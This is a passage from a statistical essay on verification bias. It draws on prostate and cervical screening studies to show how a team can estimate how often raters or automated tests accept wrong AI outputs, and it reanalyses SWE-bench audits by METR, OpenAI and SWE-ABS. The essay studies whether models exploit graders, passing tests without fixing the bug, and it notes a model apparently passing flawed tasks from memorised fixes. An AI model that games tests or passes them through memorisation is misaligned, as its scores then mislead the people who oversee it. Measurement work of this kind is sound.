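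The objection matters less for specificity. In the example with 500 patients, reducing the number of missed cancers from five to zero lowers the corrected false-positive rate only from 8.7% to 7.7%. A study of exploitation mainly needs the false-positive rate, so it is safe from the objection in the running example, where most rejected outputs are wrong and even a small sample contains plenty of wrong ones.

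This does not hold for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose only 40 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and raters have the same error rates as before. They accept 16 of the wrong outputs and reject the other 24, along with 96 correct ones. If experts re-grade a random 12 of the 120 rejections, they should find two or three wrong outputs.

| Wrong outputs among the 12 | Estimated false-positive rate | Estimated false-negative rate |
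|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12% |
| 1 | 62% | 11% |
| 2 | 44% | 10% |
| 3 | 35% | 9% |
| 4 | 29% | 8% |

The true rates are 40% and 10%. The false-positive rate is now the less reliable estimate because it depends on the rarer kind of rejected output. About 6% of such samples would contain no wrong outputs, and the team would conclude that its raters accept every wrong output. This becomes a bigger problem for studies of raters as models improve.

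### Three tests and one unexpected biopsy

In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed the results of 403 men from PROSTAGRAM, a British screening study from 2018 and 2019. Each man had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA test. Doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive, and 165 men with a positive result had one. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three tests, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because software that read the MRI scans separately had marked a lesion.

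The biopsies found clinically significant cancer in 16 men. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | Cancers with a positive test | Healthy biopsied men with a positive test | Naive sensitivity and specificity | Corrected sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 14 | 74 | 87.5%, 50.7% | 87.9%, 78.9% |
| Ultrasound | 9 | 76 | 56.3%, 49.3% | 56.3%, 78.0% |
| PSA | 6 | 29 | 37.5%, 80.7% | 36.4%, 91.6% |

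The corrected figures come from applying the Begg–Greenes correction separately to each of the eight possible combinations of test results. For men negative on all three tests, the correction relies entirely on the one man who had a biopsy. The corrected total of 18 cancers implies that he had no significant cancer, so the correction counts the other 220 as having none either. If his biopsy had found one, the correction would have added 220 more, and MRI's sensitivity would have been about 7% instead of 88%.

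Day and colleagues say they did not expect sensitivity to change much, because the men came from the general population and had no particular sign of cancer. But given that one healthy result, the estimates would have stayed close to the naive ones for any group of men. In the prevention trial, 2.3% of men with consistently normal results had a cancer with a Gleason score of at least 7, which is also PROSTAGRAM's definition of significant cancer. The same share here would mean five missed cancers and an MRI sensitivity of about 69%, while specificity would hardly change. This is only an illustration, because the men in the prevention trial were older and had no MRI.

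Day and colleagues prefer multiple imputation because it is easier to use with several tests. However, their regression treats the three tests as acting separately, much as in the example of PSA and the rectal examination, so it extrapolates from men with positive results to men with none. An ordinary regression gave a total of 19 cancers, while a version designed for small samples gave 16.

Comparing the tests requires no assumption about the 220 men, but it leaves out 17 men with a positive result who withdrew before a biopsy. MRI detected more cancers than ultrasound, 14 against 9, with about the same number of false positives. MRI detected 2.3 times as many cancers as PSA but had 2.6 times the false-positive rate, or between five and six extra false positives for each extra cancer.

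## Cervical screening with a random sample of negative results checked

PROSTAGRAM had a biopsy result for only one man whose tests were all negative, and that biopsy was unplanned. A Canadian trial of cervical screening planned hundreds of such checks. It compared the Pap test, in which a technician looks for abnormal cells under a microscope, with a test for DNA from the types of human papillomavirus (HPV) that can cause cervical cancer. *Human papillomavirus DNA versus Papanicolaou screening tests for cervical cancer* (2007) reports on 10,154 women aged 30 to 69 in Montreal and St. John's.

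Every woman had both tests at one visit, in random order. The reference grade came from colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, with biopsies. Doctors were looking for cancer or a high-grade lesion that could turn into it. They offered colposcopy to every woman with a positive result on either test and to a random sample of women with two negative results. Mayrand (2007), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Human Papillomavirus Testing Versus Pap Cytology*, gives the counts for the 9,959 women with two usable results:

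| | Women | Invited | Examined | Lesion on first biopsy | Lesion confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one positive test | 784 | 784 | 713 | 50 | 41 |
| Both tests negative | 9,175 | 1,370 | 652 | 4 | 0 |

The researchers therefore aimed to examine about 10% of the women with two negative results. Expecting up to half to refuse, they invited 20% in Montreal, but St. John's had too few colposcopy appointments for that, so they invited only 10% there. Overall, they invited 15% of these women and examined 7%.

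### Hiding the first result

The random sample also made blinding possible, because an appointment no longer meant that a woman had tested positive. Neither the doctors who examined the women nor the pathologists who read the biopsies knew the test results. Staff told each woman only that the protocol called for an examination, unless she would have refused without being told of an abnormal result. Doctors had to take a biopsy even if the cervix looked normal. About 95% of the examined women had a tissue result, whether their tests had been positive or negative.

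A German study of 8,466 women, *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening*, also included colposcopy for a random 250 women with two negative results. Independent experts reviewed photographs of the cervix without knowing any earlier findings.

Experts who re-grade model outputs should not know the raters' verdicts either. Suppose the experts in the running example can see them and agree with the raters on a quarter of the outputs the raters misjudged. They would pass 40 of the 160 wrong outputs that raters accepted and fail 15 of the 60 correct ones that raters rejected. Even if they re-graded all 1,000 outputs, the false-positive rate would appear to be 32% instead of 40%, and the false-negative rate 7% instead of 10%. Shuffling accepted and rejected outputs into one queue avoids this, provided the team also removes the raters' scores and comments.

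### Naive and corrected accuracy

Mayrand calculated each test's accuracy from the half of the women who had that test first. The naive figures use only the women who had a colposcopy.

| | Naive sensitivity | Corrected sensitivity (95% interval) | Naive specificity | Corrected specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pap test | 57.1% | 55.4% (33.6% to 77.2%) | 80.6% | 96.8% (96.3% to 97.3%) |
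| HPV test | 95.0% | 94.6% (84.2% to 100%) | 60.9% | 94.1% (93.4% to 94.8%) |

The correction lowers the HPV test's false-positive rate from 39% to 6% and the Pap test's from 19% to 3%. Sensitivity hardly changes, because the 652 examinations of women with two negative results found no confirmed lesions for the correction to scale up.

The specificity estimate is precise to within a percentage point, but the interval for the Pap test's sensitivity, which was estimated from only 21 confirmed lesions, is more than 43 points wide. Mayrand had planned for 80 lesions in each half of the trial, assuming that 1.6% of women would have one, but the share was about 0.4%. Enrolment also fell short of the 12,000 women originally planned in the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *The Canadian Cervical Cancer Screening Trial* (2005).

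These results count a lesion only if tissue taken later confirmed it. Mayrand also reports very different results that count any lesion found on the first biopsy. With this definition, correction lowers the HPV test's sensitivity from 82.8% to 45.9%. The drop comes from women with two negative results whose first biopsy showed a lesion. There were four, all in Montreal, where each examined woman represented nine or ten others. Three of them were in the half of the trial used for the HPV test, and they add about 27 estimated missed lesions, more than the 24 that the test found.

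The published 45.9% matches a calculation that scales up each city's results separately. An analysis has to use the same groups as the sampling did, and women in Montreal were twice as likely to receive an invitation. Pooling the cities would have ignored that difference and given about 37%.

Mayrand prefers the stricter definition. Tissue taken later confirmed 40 of the 46 lesions in HPV-positive women but only one of the eight in HPV-negative women, which suggests that many of those eight were false alarms. However, in one of the four influential cases, doctors destroyed the abnormal tissue without taking another biopsy, so there was no later tissue to confirm the lesion. The stricter definition also corrects only false alarms, because a woman whose first biopsy missed a lesion didn't get a second biopsy.

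A re-grading team could easily do the same thing by having a second expert check only the rejected outputs that the first expert called correct, since any mistakes among them are scaled up along with the outputs that really are correct. This would remove those mistakes but leave in place the ones where the first expert called a correct output incorrect. The second expert should see a random sample of both kinds of grade.

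### Women who declined

The researchers randomly chose which women with two negative results to invite for the examination, but only 48% of those invited had it, compared with 91% of the invited women with a positive result. If women's reasons for attending were related to their risk of disease, this reintroduced selection bias.

Mayrand looked for signs of this by comparing the women who came with those who did not. In Montreal they were similar in age, marital status, contraception, smoking and history of abnormal Pap tests. In St. John's the women who came were older. In the half of the trial used for the HPV test, 27% of those who came were in their thirties, compared with 57% of those who stayed away. Younger women were more likely to have HPV, so the sample may have slightly under-represented women at risk. The comparison covered only what the researchers recorded, so it could not show,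 for example, whether women with worrying symptoms were keener to come.

*Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a study of 2,331 women in India, treats refusal as one more stage of sampling. Of the 781 women who came for colposcopy, 670 had a biopsy result. The researchers weighted these 670 to represent all 781, separately for each of the eight combinations of three test results, then weighted them again to represent the whole group. This method makes good use of the data, but it assumes that women who refused were as likely to have disease as women with the same test results who accepted.

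Experts may skip an output because it is too long, outside their field or impossible to settle. Suppose a team draws 60 of the 300 rejected outputs at random, and 12 are correct and 48 wrong. The experts skip 6 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones. They find 6 correct outputs among the 45 they grade, which scales up to 40 among the 300, whereas the full sample would have given 60. The estimated false-negative rate is then 6.9% instead of 10%, and the false-positive rate is 38% instead of 40%. Replacing the skipped outputs with easier ones would hide the skips without removing the bias.

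The team can at least report how much the 15 skipped outputs might change the error rates. The false-positive and false-negative rates would be 37% and 5% if all 15 were wrong, and 45% and 16% if all were correct. The team could also pick a few of the skipped outputs at random and spend as long as necessary checking them.

### Why a random draw makes the assumption true

With the liver and heart scans, analysts had to assume that the missing results were missing at random, because doctors had chosen which patients to verify for reasons that nobody fully recorded. In a random-sample design, a computer draws the outputs to re-grade, using probabilities that the team sets in advance. These probabilities can depend on the rater's verdict but not on whether the output is correct, which nobody knows yet. If experts grade every output drawn, the missing-at-random assumption is true by design.

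The idea is older than the medical literature on verification bias. Evans, Guttman and colleagues trace it to Tenenbein, who proposed "double sampling" in the early 1970s to estimate how common a category is. A cheap, fallible method classifies everything, and an infallible one classifies a portion. Bross had shown in 1954 that correcting the fallible method's estimate requires both of its error rates. In the running example, 60% of outputs are correct, but raters accept 70%. They accept 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, so the true share is (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4), or 60%. In 2002, McNamee and, separately, Obuchowski and Zhou developed two-stage designs for studies that aim to estimate the error rates themselves.

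### The running example with 60 random rejections

Suppose experts re-grade all 700 accepted outputs and a random 60 of the 300 rejected ones. On average, they find that 12 of the 60 are correct and 48 are wrong, so the Begg–Greenes correction again gives a false-positive rate of 40% and a false-negative rate of 10%.

For these 1,000 outputs, the only uncertainty is how many of the other 240 rejections are correct. The estimated number of correct rejections has a standard error of

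- 300 × √[ (0.2 × 0.8 / 60) × (1 − 60/300) ] = 13.9

where the last factor reflects the fact that the experts have already seen a fifth of the rejections. Near the true value, each additional correct rejection raises the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points and the false-negative rate by 0.15. The standard errors are therefore about 1.4 points for the false-positive rate and 2.1 for the false-negative rate.

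These figures describe how the raters did on this batch. If the team wants to estimate how the raters would do on further outputs from the same model, it has to treat the 1,000 outputs as a sample. The formula used for the liver scans does this, and gives standard errors of 2.8 and 2.4 points. The rest of the calculations use that formula, because a claim about exploitation is about a model and its raters in general.

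### Splitting a fixed budget

Few teams can afford to re-grade every accepted output, so they have to decide how to divide the experts' time. Let *e₁* be the error share among accepted outputs and *e₀* the share of rejected outputs that are wrong. With A accepted and R rejected outputs, the odds that raters accept a wrong output are (A × *e₁*) / (R × *e₀*). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

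- log-odds = log(A/R) + log *e₁* − log *e₀*

If experts re-grade *m₁* accepted and *m₀* rejected outputs, chosen at random, the variance of the log-odds is approximately

- N/(A × R) + (1 − *e₁*)/(*e₁* × *m₁*) + (1 − *e₀*)/(*e₀* × *m₀*)

The number of re-grades affects only the last two terms. For a fixed total, their sum is smallest when

- *m₁* / *m₀* = √[ ((1 − *e₁*)/*e₁*) / ((1 − *e₀*)/*e₀*) ]

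In the running example, there are 540/160 = 3.375 correct outputs for each wrong one among accepted outputs, and 60/240 = 0.25 among rejected outputs. The first ratio is 13.5 times the second, and the square root of 13.5 is about 3.67. The experts should therefore re-grade 3.67 accepted outputs for each rejected one, so about 79% of their re-grades go to accepted outputs.

Most rejected outputs are wrong, so a small sample is enough to estimate the proportion of wrong outputs among them with little relative error. Only a minority of accepted outputs are wrong, so estimating that proportion with the same relative error takes many more re-grades. The formula for the false-negative rate uses the proportions of correct outputs instead, and about 79% of the re-grades should go to rejected outputs.

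The 13.5 is the product of odds from the discussion of the thallium scans, so the best split is even when raters guess and becomes more uneven as they get better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, used Begg and Greenes' formulas to solve the same problem for medical tests. To estimate the sensitivity of a test with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, for a disease that affects 1% of people, positive results should make up 6.2% of those checked. The square-root rule gives the same answer. This split requires about 11% fewer checks in total than checking positives and negatives at equal rates, which would make positives 1.7% of those checked. The reduction is about half of the checks when sensitivity is 30%, and negligible when it is above 80%.

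With 200 re-grades in the running example, the standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Accepted re-graded | Rejected re-graded | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 190 | 10 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 157 | 43 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 140 | 60 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 43 | 157 | 7.0 | 1.7 |

A study of exploitation is therefore right to use most of its re-grades on accepted outputs, but if it uses all 200 there, it can't estimate either rate. Moving 43 of them to rejected outputs gives the best available design for estimating the false-positive rate. A split of 140 accepted and 60 rejected, which a simple random sample of all outputs would give on average, does almost as well. A team that cares about both rates could reasonably divide its re-grades evenly.

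Statistical modelling is a poor substitute for those 43 re-grades. Arifin and Yusof mention a Bayesian method, developed by Hajivandi and colleagues, for studies that check no negative results. The method has to estimate how common the disease is, which can't be done from the checked positives alone, so its result depends on the analyst's prior assumptions.

### How many re-grades a comparison needs

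The variance formula also gives the total number of re-grades for a chosen precision. Using the best split, a standard error of *s* for a false-positive rate F requires

- *m₁* + *m₀* = (√[(1 − *e₁*)/*e₁*] + √[(1 − *e₀*)/*e₀*])² / ( [*s* / (F(1 − F))]² − N/(A × R) )

For a standard error of 3 points, the running example needs about 503 re-grades, 395 of accepted outputs and 108 of rejected ones. If a team measures two models this precisely, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.2 points. The team would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of roughly 12 points, such as a rise in the false-positive rate from 40% to 52%, but could easily miss smaller effects of training.

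A precise estimate is harder to get when the model improves. In an earlier example, further training cut the number of wrong outputs from 400 to 200 in 1,000, while raters came to accept 60% of the wrong outputs. With only 200 wrong outputs, re-grading all 1,000 outputs still leaves a standard error of 3.5 points, so the team needs more outputs with a rater's verdict to reach 3. With 3,000 such outputs, about 905 re-grades would be enough. Ordinary verdicts cost much less than expert grades, so collecting more of them is often the cheaper way to gain precision.

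### Using the raters' confidence

A team can do better still by dividing the rejected outputs into groups before drawing the sample. In an earlier example, raters rejected 300 outputs. They were unsure about 100, of which 50 were correct, and confident about the other 200, of which 10 were correct. Simple random sampling does not use this difference.

The best way to divide a sample between groups is in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its grades. This is 100 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 50, for the unsure group and 200 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 44, for the confident group. Of 60 re-grades, 32 should therefore go to the unsure rejections and 28 to the confident ones. For the batch of 1,000 outputs, with all accepted outputs re-graded, the results are:

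| How the 60 rejections are chosen | Standard error, false-positive rate | Standard error, false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 300 | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 20 unsure, 40 confident | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 32 unsure, 28 confident | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

If the team didn't split the rejections into groups, it would need to re-grade about 90 random rejections to match the last row. The confident group gets nearly half of the re-grades, even though most of its outputs are wrong, because it is twice as large and each correct output found in it represents about seven in the group. Leaving the confident group out would recreate the original problem on a smaller scale.

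### Starting with a pilot sample

These formulas require the shares that the study is meant to find. One solution is to spend part of the budget on a pilot and use its results to decide how to spend the rest. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* tests this approach in simulated studies of error-prone health data. Researchers chose half of the records to be checked without knowing the best allocation, then used the results to choose the other half. This was 88% as efficient as the ideal design, which requires knowing the answer in advance. Splitting the second half into two waves gave the same efficiency.

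In the running example, a team with 200 re-grades could begin with 50 accepted and 50 rejected outputs. Suppose it finds 11 wrong outputs among the accepted ones and 10 correct outputs among the rejected ones. The square-root rule then assigns 79% of the re-grades, or 158, to accepted outputs and 42 to rejected ones. The team has already re-graded 50 rejected outputs, so the remaining 100 re-grades all go to accepted ones, for a final split of 150 and 50. The standard error for the false-positive rate is 4.3 points, the same to one decimal place as with the ideal split. The pilot results count towards the final estimate because the experts chose outputs at random within each verdict both times.

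### When the sample contains no mistaken rejections

If none of the re-graded rejections is correct, the estimated false-negative rate is zero, and the usual formula also gives a standard error of zero for the share of rejected outputs that are correct. That standard error is misleading because a random sample can miss the correct outputs. If a share *q* of the rejected outputs is correct, a random sample of *m* contains none of them with a probability of about (1 − *q*)^*m*. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on *q* of 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*), or roughly 3/*m*.

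In the running example, if a sample of 60 rejected outputs contained no correct ones, at most about 5% of all the rejected outputs, or 15, would be correct. The false-negative rate would be at most 2.7%, and the false-positive rate would be between 34.8% and 36%, leaving aside the uncertainty about further outputs. A sample of 10 with no correct outputs would be much weaker evidence, because up to 78 of the rejected outputs could still be correct, giving a false-negative rate of up to 12.6%.

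The cervical trial's result is less secure than it looks, because even a small upper limit on the rate of missed lesions allows for many of them when multiplied by a large number of unchecked cases. The trial found no confirmed lesion in 652 women with two negative results, which puts the upper limit at 0.46%. At that rate, there would be 42 missed lesions among all 9,175 such women, about as many as the 41 that the trial confirmed. The HPV test's sensitivity could then be as low as 47%, and the Pap test's 28%. The published interval of 84% to 100% for the HPV test excludes this possibility, apparently because it treats the observed zero as exact. The HPV test would still detect about 1.7 times as large a share of lesions as the Pap test, since the missed lesions lower both sensitivities in nearly the same proportion.

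Mayrand concedes that more examinations might have found disease, but notes that seven trials, including this one, found no high-grade lesions in more than 3,000 colposcopies of women with two negative results. If those women were comparable, the upper limit would fall to about 0.1%, and the HPV test's sensitivity would be at least 78%. The count leaves out a study in Zimbabwe that found some high-grade lesions in such women. Mayrand considers that study inconclusive because it did not require biopsies and some of the women had weakened immune systems.

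Raters who reject most of what they see create the same difficulty. Suppose they accept 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, 771 of the accepted outputs are correct, and experts find no correct output in a random sample of 60 of the 9,000 rejected outputs. Up to 438 rejected outputs could still be correct, so the false-negative rate could be as high as 36%.

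## Coding benchmarks in which only passes or only failures were reviewed again

Automated tests can take the rater's place. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI coding agents, has 500 tasks based on real bug reports, or "issues", from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent reads an issue and writes a patch, or proposed code change, without seeing the tests. A patch that passes every test counts as correct. Like a rater, tests can pass a faulty patch, because they may not run the code that is still broken, and they can fail a working patch, for instance because it gives a function an unexpected name.

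In several studies, experienced engineers have re-graded the tests' verdicts, but they usually concentrated on either passes or failures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mostly reviewed passes, while OpenAI mostly reviewed failures.

### Maintainers review the patches that passed

In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues in three projects. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They were not told who had written which patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 68%. A model with a merge rate of 34% would therefore score 50%.

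After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR also concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed.

The "roughly half" figure is the share of test-passing patches that maintainers would not merge, so patches that failed the tests don't affect it. The 24-point gap is the difference between the share of all patches that passed and the share of all patches that maintainers would merge. Failing patches could affect this gap because maintainers might merge some of them, but METR's main analysis assumes they would merge none.

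The maintainers could also reject a working patch for poor code quality, which the tests don't measure. When METR instead counted any passing patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Because the maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them more lenient.

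### One valid patch among 27 issues

METR gives two reasons for treating failing patches as unmergeable. Developers had already screened the benchmark for tests that reject valid fixes, and maintainers who reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, found only one issue (3.7%) in which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

One such issue in a sample of 27 gives an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 19.0% for the true rate. If the true rate were 19%, a random sample of 27 would contain at most one such issue 2.5% of the time.

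The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect on the gap. Five models and 95 issues make 475 patches, and METR excluded about 2% as corrupted, which leaves about 465. Of these, 265 passed and about 200 failed. An unadjusted gap of 34.9 points means that maintainers rejected about 162 of the passing patches and accepted about 103.

If 19% of the failing patches were mergeable, that would be 38 patches, or 8.2% of all patches. Dividing 8.2% by 68%, as METR does for the passing patches, gives 12 percentage points, which would reduce the gap from 24 points to 12.

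| Share of failing patches that maintainers would merge | Adjusted gap (points) | Tests' false-positive rate | Tests' false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (METR's main analysis) | 24 | 45% | 0% |
| 3.7% (1 in 27) | 22 | 46% | 7% |
| 19.0% (upper end of the interval) | 12 | 50% | 27% |
| 38% | 0 | 57% | 43% |

At the upper end of the interval, test scores therefore still overstate merge rates, as METR concluded, but by half as much. The gap would disappear only if maintainers merged about 38% of the failing patches.

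The interval may be too narrow because its calculation treats the 27 issues as a random sample. METR says it did not deliberately randomize its choice of the 31 patches. They came from a pilot and a later check, and if those included unusually poor patches, the true rate could be above 19%. The calculation also applies a per-issue rate to individual patches.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 32 acceptances among 47 human patches. Its exact interval is about 53% to 81%. That uncertainty alone would put the gap anywhere from 15 to 30 points, and METR's standard error does not include it. The gap would vanish if the baseline were 53% and maintainers would merge 19% of the failing patches, but it would be a considerable coincidence for both figures to be at the ends of their intervals.

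### What the tests' error rates are

The last two columns of the table treat the maintainers' decisions as correct. They follow from the same estimated counts, shown here with 3.7% of the failing patches mergeable:

| | Maintainers would merge | Maintainers would not merge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 103 | 162 | 265 |
| Failed the tests | 7 | 193 | 200 |
| Total | 110 | 355 | 465 |

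The false-positive rate is 162/355, or 46%, and the error share among passing patches is 162/265, or 61%. If maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one, as METR's adjustment assumes, the false-positive rate falls to about 38%. The false-negative rate stays at 7% because the adjustment raises the number of good patches by the same factor among passes and failures.

METR's appendix introduces the term "false positive rate" with the question of what share of passing patches maintainers merge. That share, about 39% here, is the positive predictive value, whereas the false positive rate is the share of unmergeable patches that pass.

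*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar substitution. Of 216 patches that passed the tests but differed from the known solution, a further check rejected four, and the paper calls this "a false-positive rate of 1.85%". It describes the 216 as "the entire population in which a scoring false positive could occur". They do include every possible false positive, which probably explains the mistake, but the denominator of a false-positive rate is all incorrect patches, including those that failed the tests.

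The difference between the two rates affects how to read METR's results over time. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which METR regards as weak evidence. Test scores rose by roughly 28 points a year, so if maintainers had rejected a constant share of passing patches, about 43% after adjustment, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year. The slower rise in merge rates is therefore not by itself a sign that newer models are better at passing tests without solving the problem.

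Suppose maintainers rejected 61% of each model's passing patches and would have rejected all of the failing ones. The false-positive rate, which is the share of unmergeable patches that the tests accept, would then have risen. It would be 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model, which passed on 30 of the 95 issues, and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed on 63. METR found that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to having only code-quality problems. A patch that improves in this way but still falls short of the maintainers' standard becomes a false positive, so the rate can rise even if the newer model doesn't exploit the tests.

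### Engineers review the tasks that models failed

OpenAI looked for the opposite error, correct patches marked as failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems.

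In one task, models had to fix a function in SymPy, a mathematics library. The tests came from a change that had fixed three issues, but the task description covered only one, so models often fixed that issue and still failed the tests.

The 59.4% comes from tasks on which a strong model struggled, where flawed tasks are bound to be more common. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point about the audit in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* and note that an estimate for the complete benchmark would require a representative sample. The share of flawed tasks is 16.4% (82/500) if all 362 unreviewed tasks are sound, and higher otherwise.

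OpenAI initially recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but later audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks after examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

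That estimate lies between the two reviews' figures for the whole benchmark, 27.4% and 34.1%, both of which count all 445 unflagged tasks as sound. The table shows what happens to the engineers' figures if some unreviewed tasks have flaws as well:

| Share of unreviewed tasks that are flawed | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.4% | 34.1% |
| 5% | 20.0% | 37.1% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 40.2% |
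| 25% | 34.5% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 88.8% | 94.9% |

Checking a random sample of the unreviewed tasks would have narrowed these ranges with little extra work. If engineers had reviewed 60 randomly chosen unflagged Pro tasks and found none broken, the total share of broken tasks would probably be no higher than 37%.

The number of unreviewed tasks that are flawed depends on the kind of flaw. If o3 solves a task in nearly every attempt, the task's tests can't be rejecting most correct patches, unless o3 has memorised the original fix. Tests that are too lenient make a task easier to pass, so an audit of failures will tend to miss them. The Pro audit was not purely a review of failures, and its engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post whose author audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude, lists lenient tests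 among the most common problems. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one.

An earlier audit of failures estimated a much lower share of invalid tasks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions had solved. They examined 40 and judged 14 invalid, which suggests about 30 invalid tasks among the 85, or 6% of the benchmark. If the rate was the same among tasks that only one or two submissions had solved, the total would be 10%. They put the share between 5% and 10%, but OpenAI's audit found 16.4% even with every unreviewed task counted as sound. OpenAI examined more tasks and found flaws in a larger share of them, so part of the disagreement must be about what counts as a flaw.

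### Putting the two reviews together

OpenAI's audit is also relevant to METR's assumption that the tests reject almost no valid patches. Suppose 16.4% of METR's 465 patches, or about 76, were for flawed tasks and all of them failed. If maintainers had merged these at the same rate as passing patches, they would have accepted about 30. That is 15% of the failing patches, well above METR's 3.7% but still inside the exact interval. The gap would then shrink from 24 to about 15 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because some patches for flawed tasks pass, and those that fail may have real faults.

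The benchmark's history makes errors of the other kind more likely. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the original SWE-bench. They rated whether each description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They did not rate whether the tests would accept wrong solutions, although they could report other major problems in a free-text field. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks may explain some of that increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

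### Why one-sided reviews change scores in one direction

Suppose *P* of *N* patches pass the tests and *F* fail. Let *e* be the share of passing patches that are wrong and *c* the share of failing patches that are correct. The reported score is *P*/*N*. After a review that corrects every mistake it looks for, the score becomes

- passes only: (*P* − *eP*) / *N*
- failures only: (*P* + *cF*) / *N*
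- both: (*P* − *eP* + *cF*) / *N*

Neither *e* nor *c* can be negative, so re-checking only passes cannot raise a score, and re-checking only failures cannot lower it. In the running example, raters accept 700 of 1,000 outputs, but 600 are correct.

| What experts re-grade | Model's apparent score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Accepted outputs only | 54% |
| Rejected outputs only | 76% |
| Everything | 60% |

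Re-grading only the accepted outputs turns a score that is 10 points too high into one that is 6 points too low. This kind of review can only lower the score, so a drop isn't evidence that the original score was too high. The size of the drop is still informative because it measures one kind of error, wrongly accepted outputs.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-checked passes on a much larger scale by using a language model to write stricter tests. Some of these tests run lines of code that the original tests had missed. For others, the model first wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, then added tests to catch them. In one Django task, a database password had to be converted to text before use. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

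The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank from first to fifth. Yu and colleagues describe the original scores as inflated. However, 30 agents and 500 tasks make 15,000 patches, so 3,959 had failed the original tests, and the study did not retest them. OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks would account for up to 2,460 of the 15,000. If half of those were correct patches that the original tests had rejected, counting them as passes would reduce the average fall from 14.6 points to 6.4.

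Stricter tests can reject valid patches. Wu and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS team checked the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that, for 53 tasks, some tests depended on the behaviour of the original human patch. The team revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

Yu and colleagues found weaknesses in the tests for 251 tasks. Even if these included all 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, the other 113 would be 31% of the 362 tasks it did not review. So it is reasonable to assume only that the unreviewed tasks don't have overly strict tests.

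The rule about direction holds only if nothing else changes. METR's adjustment can break it, because dividing by 68% would put the merge rate above the test score if maintainers accepted more than 68% of passing patches. Removing flawed tasks instead of correcting their verdicts can also break it, because removal raises a model's score only if the model did worse on those tasks than on the rest. At the time of OpenAI's first audit, the top model scored 80.9%. If it had failed all 82 flawed tasks, removing them would raise its score to 96.8%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from memory. In one, the model recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention. If the top model had likewise passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, removing all 82 would raise its score only to about 89%.

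Wu and colleagues add that the patches must stay fixed. If an agent can see the stricter tests and try again, it may write different patches, and its score could rise or fall.

### Retesting only the disagreements

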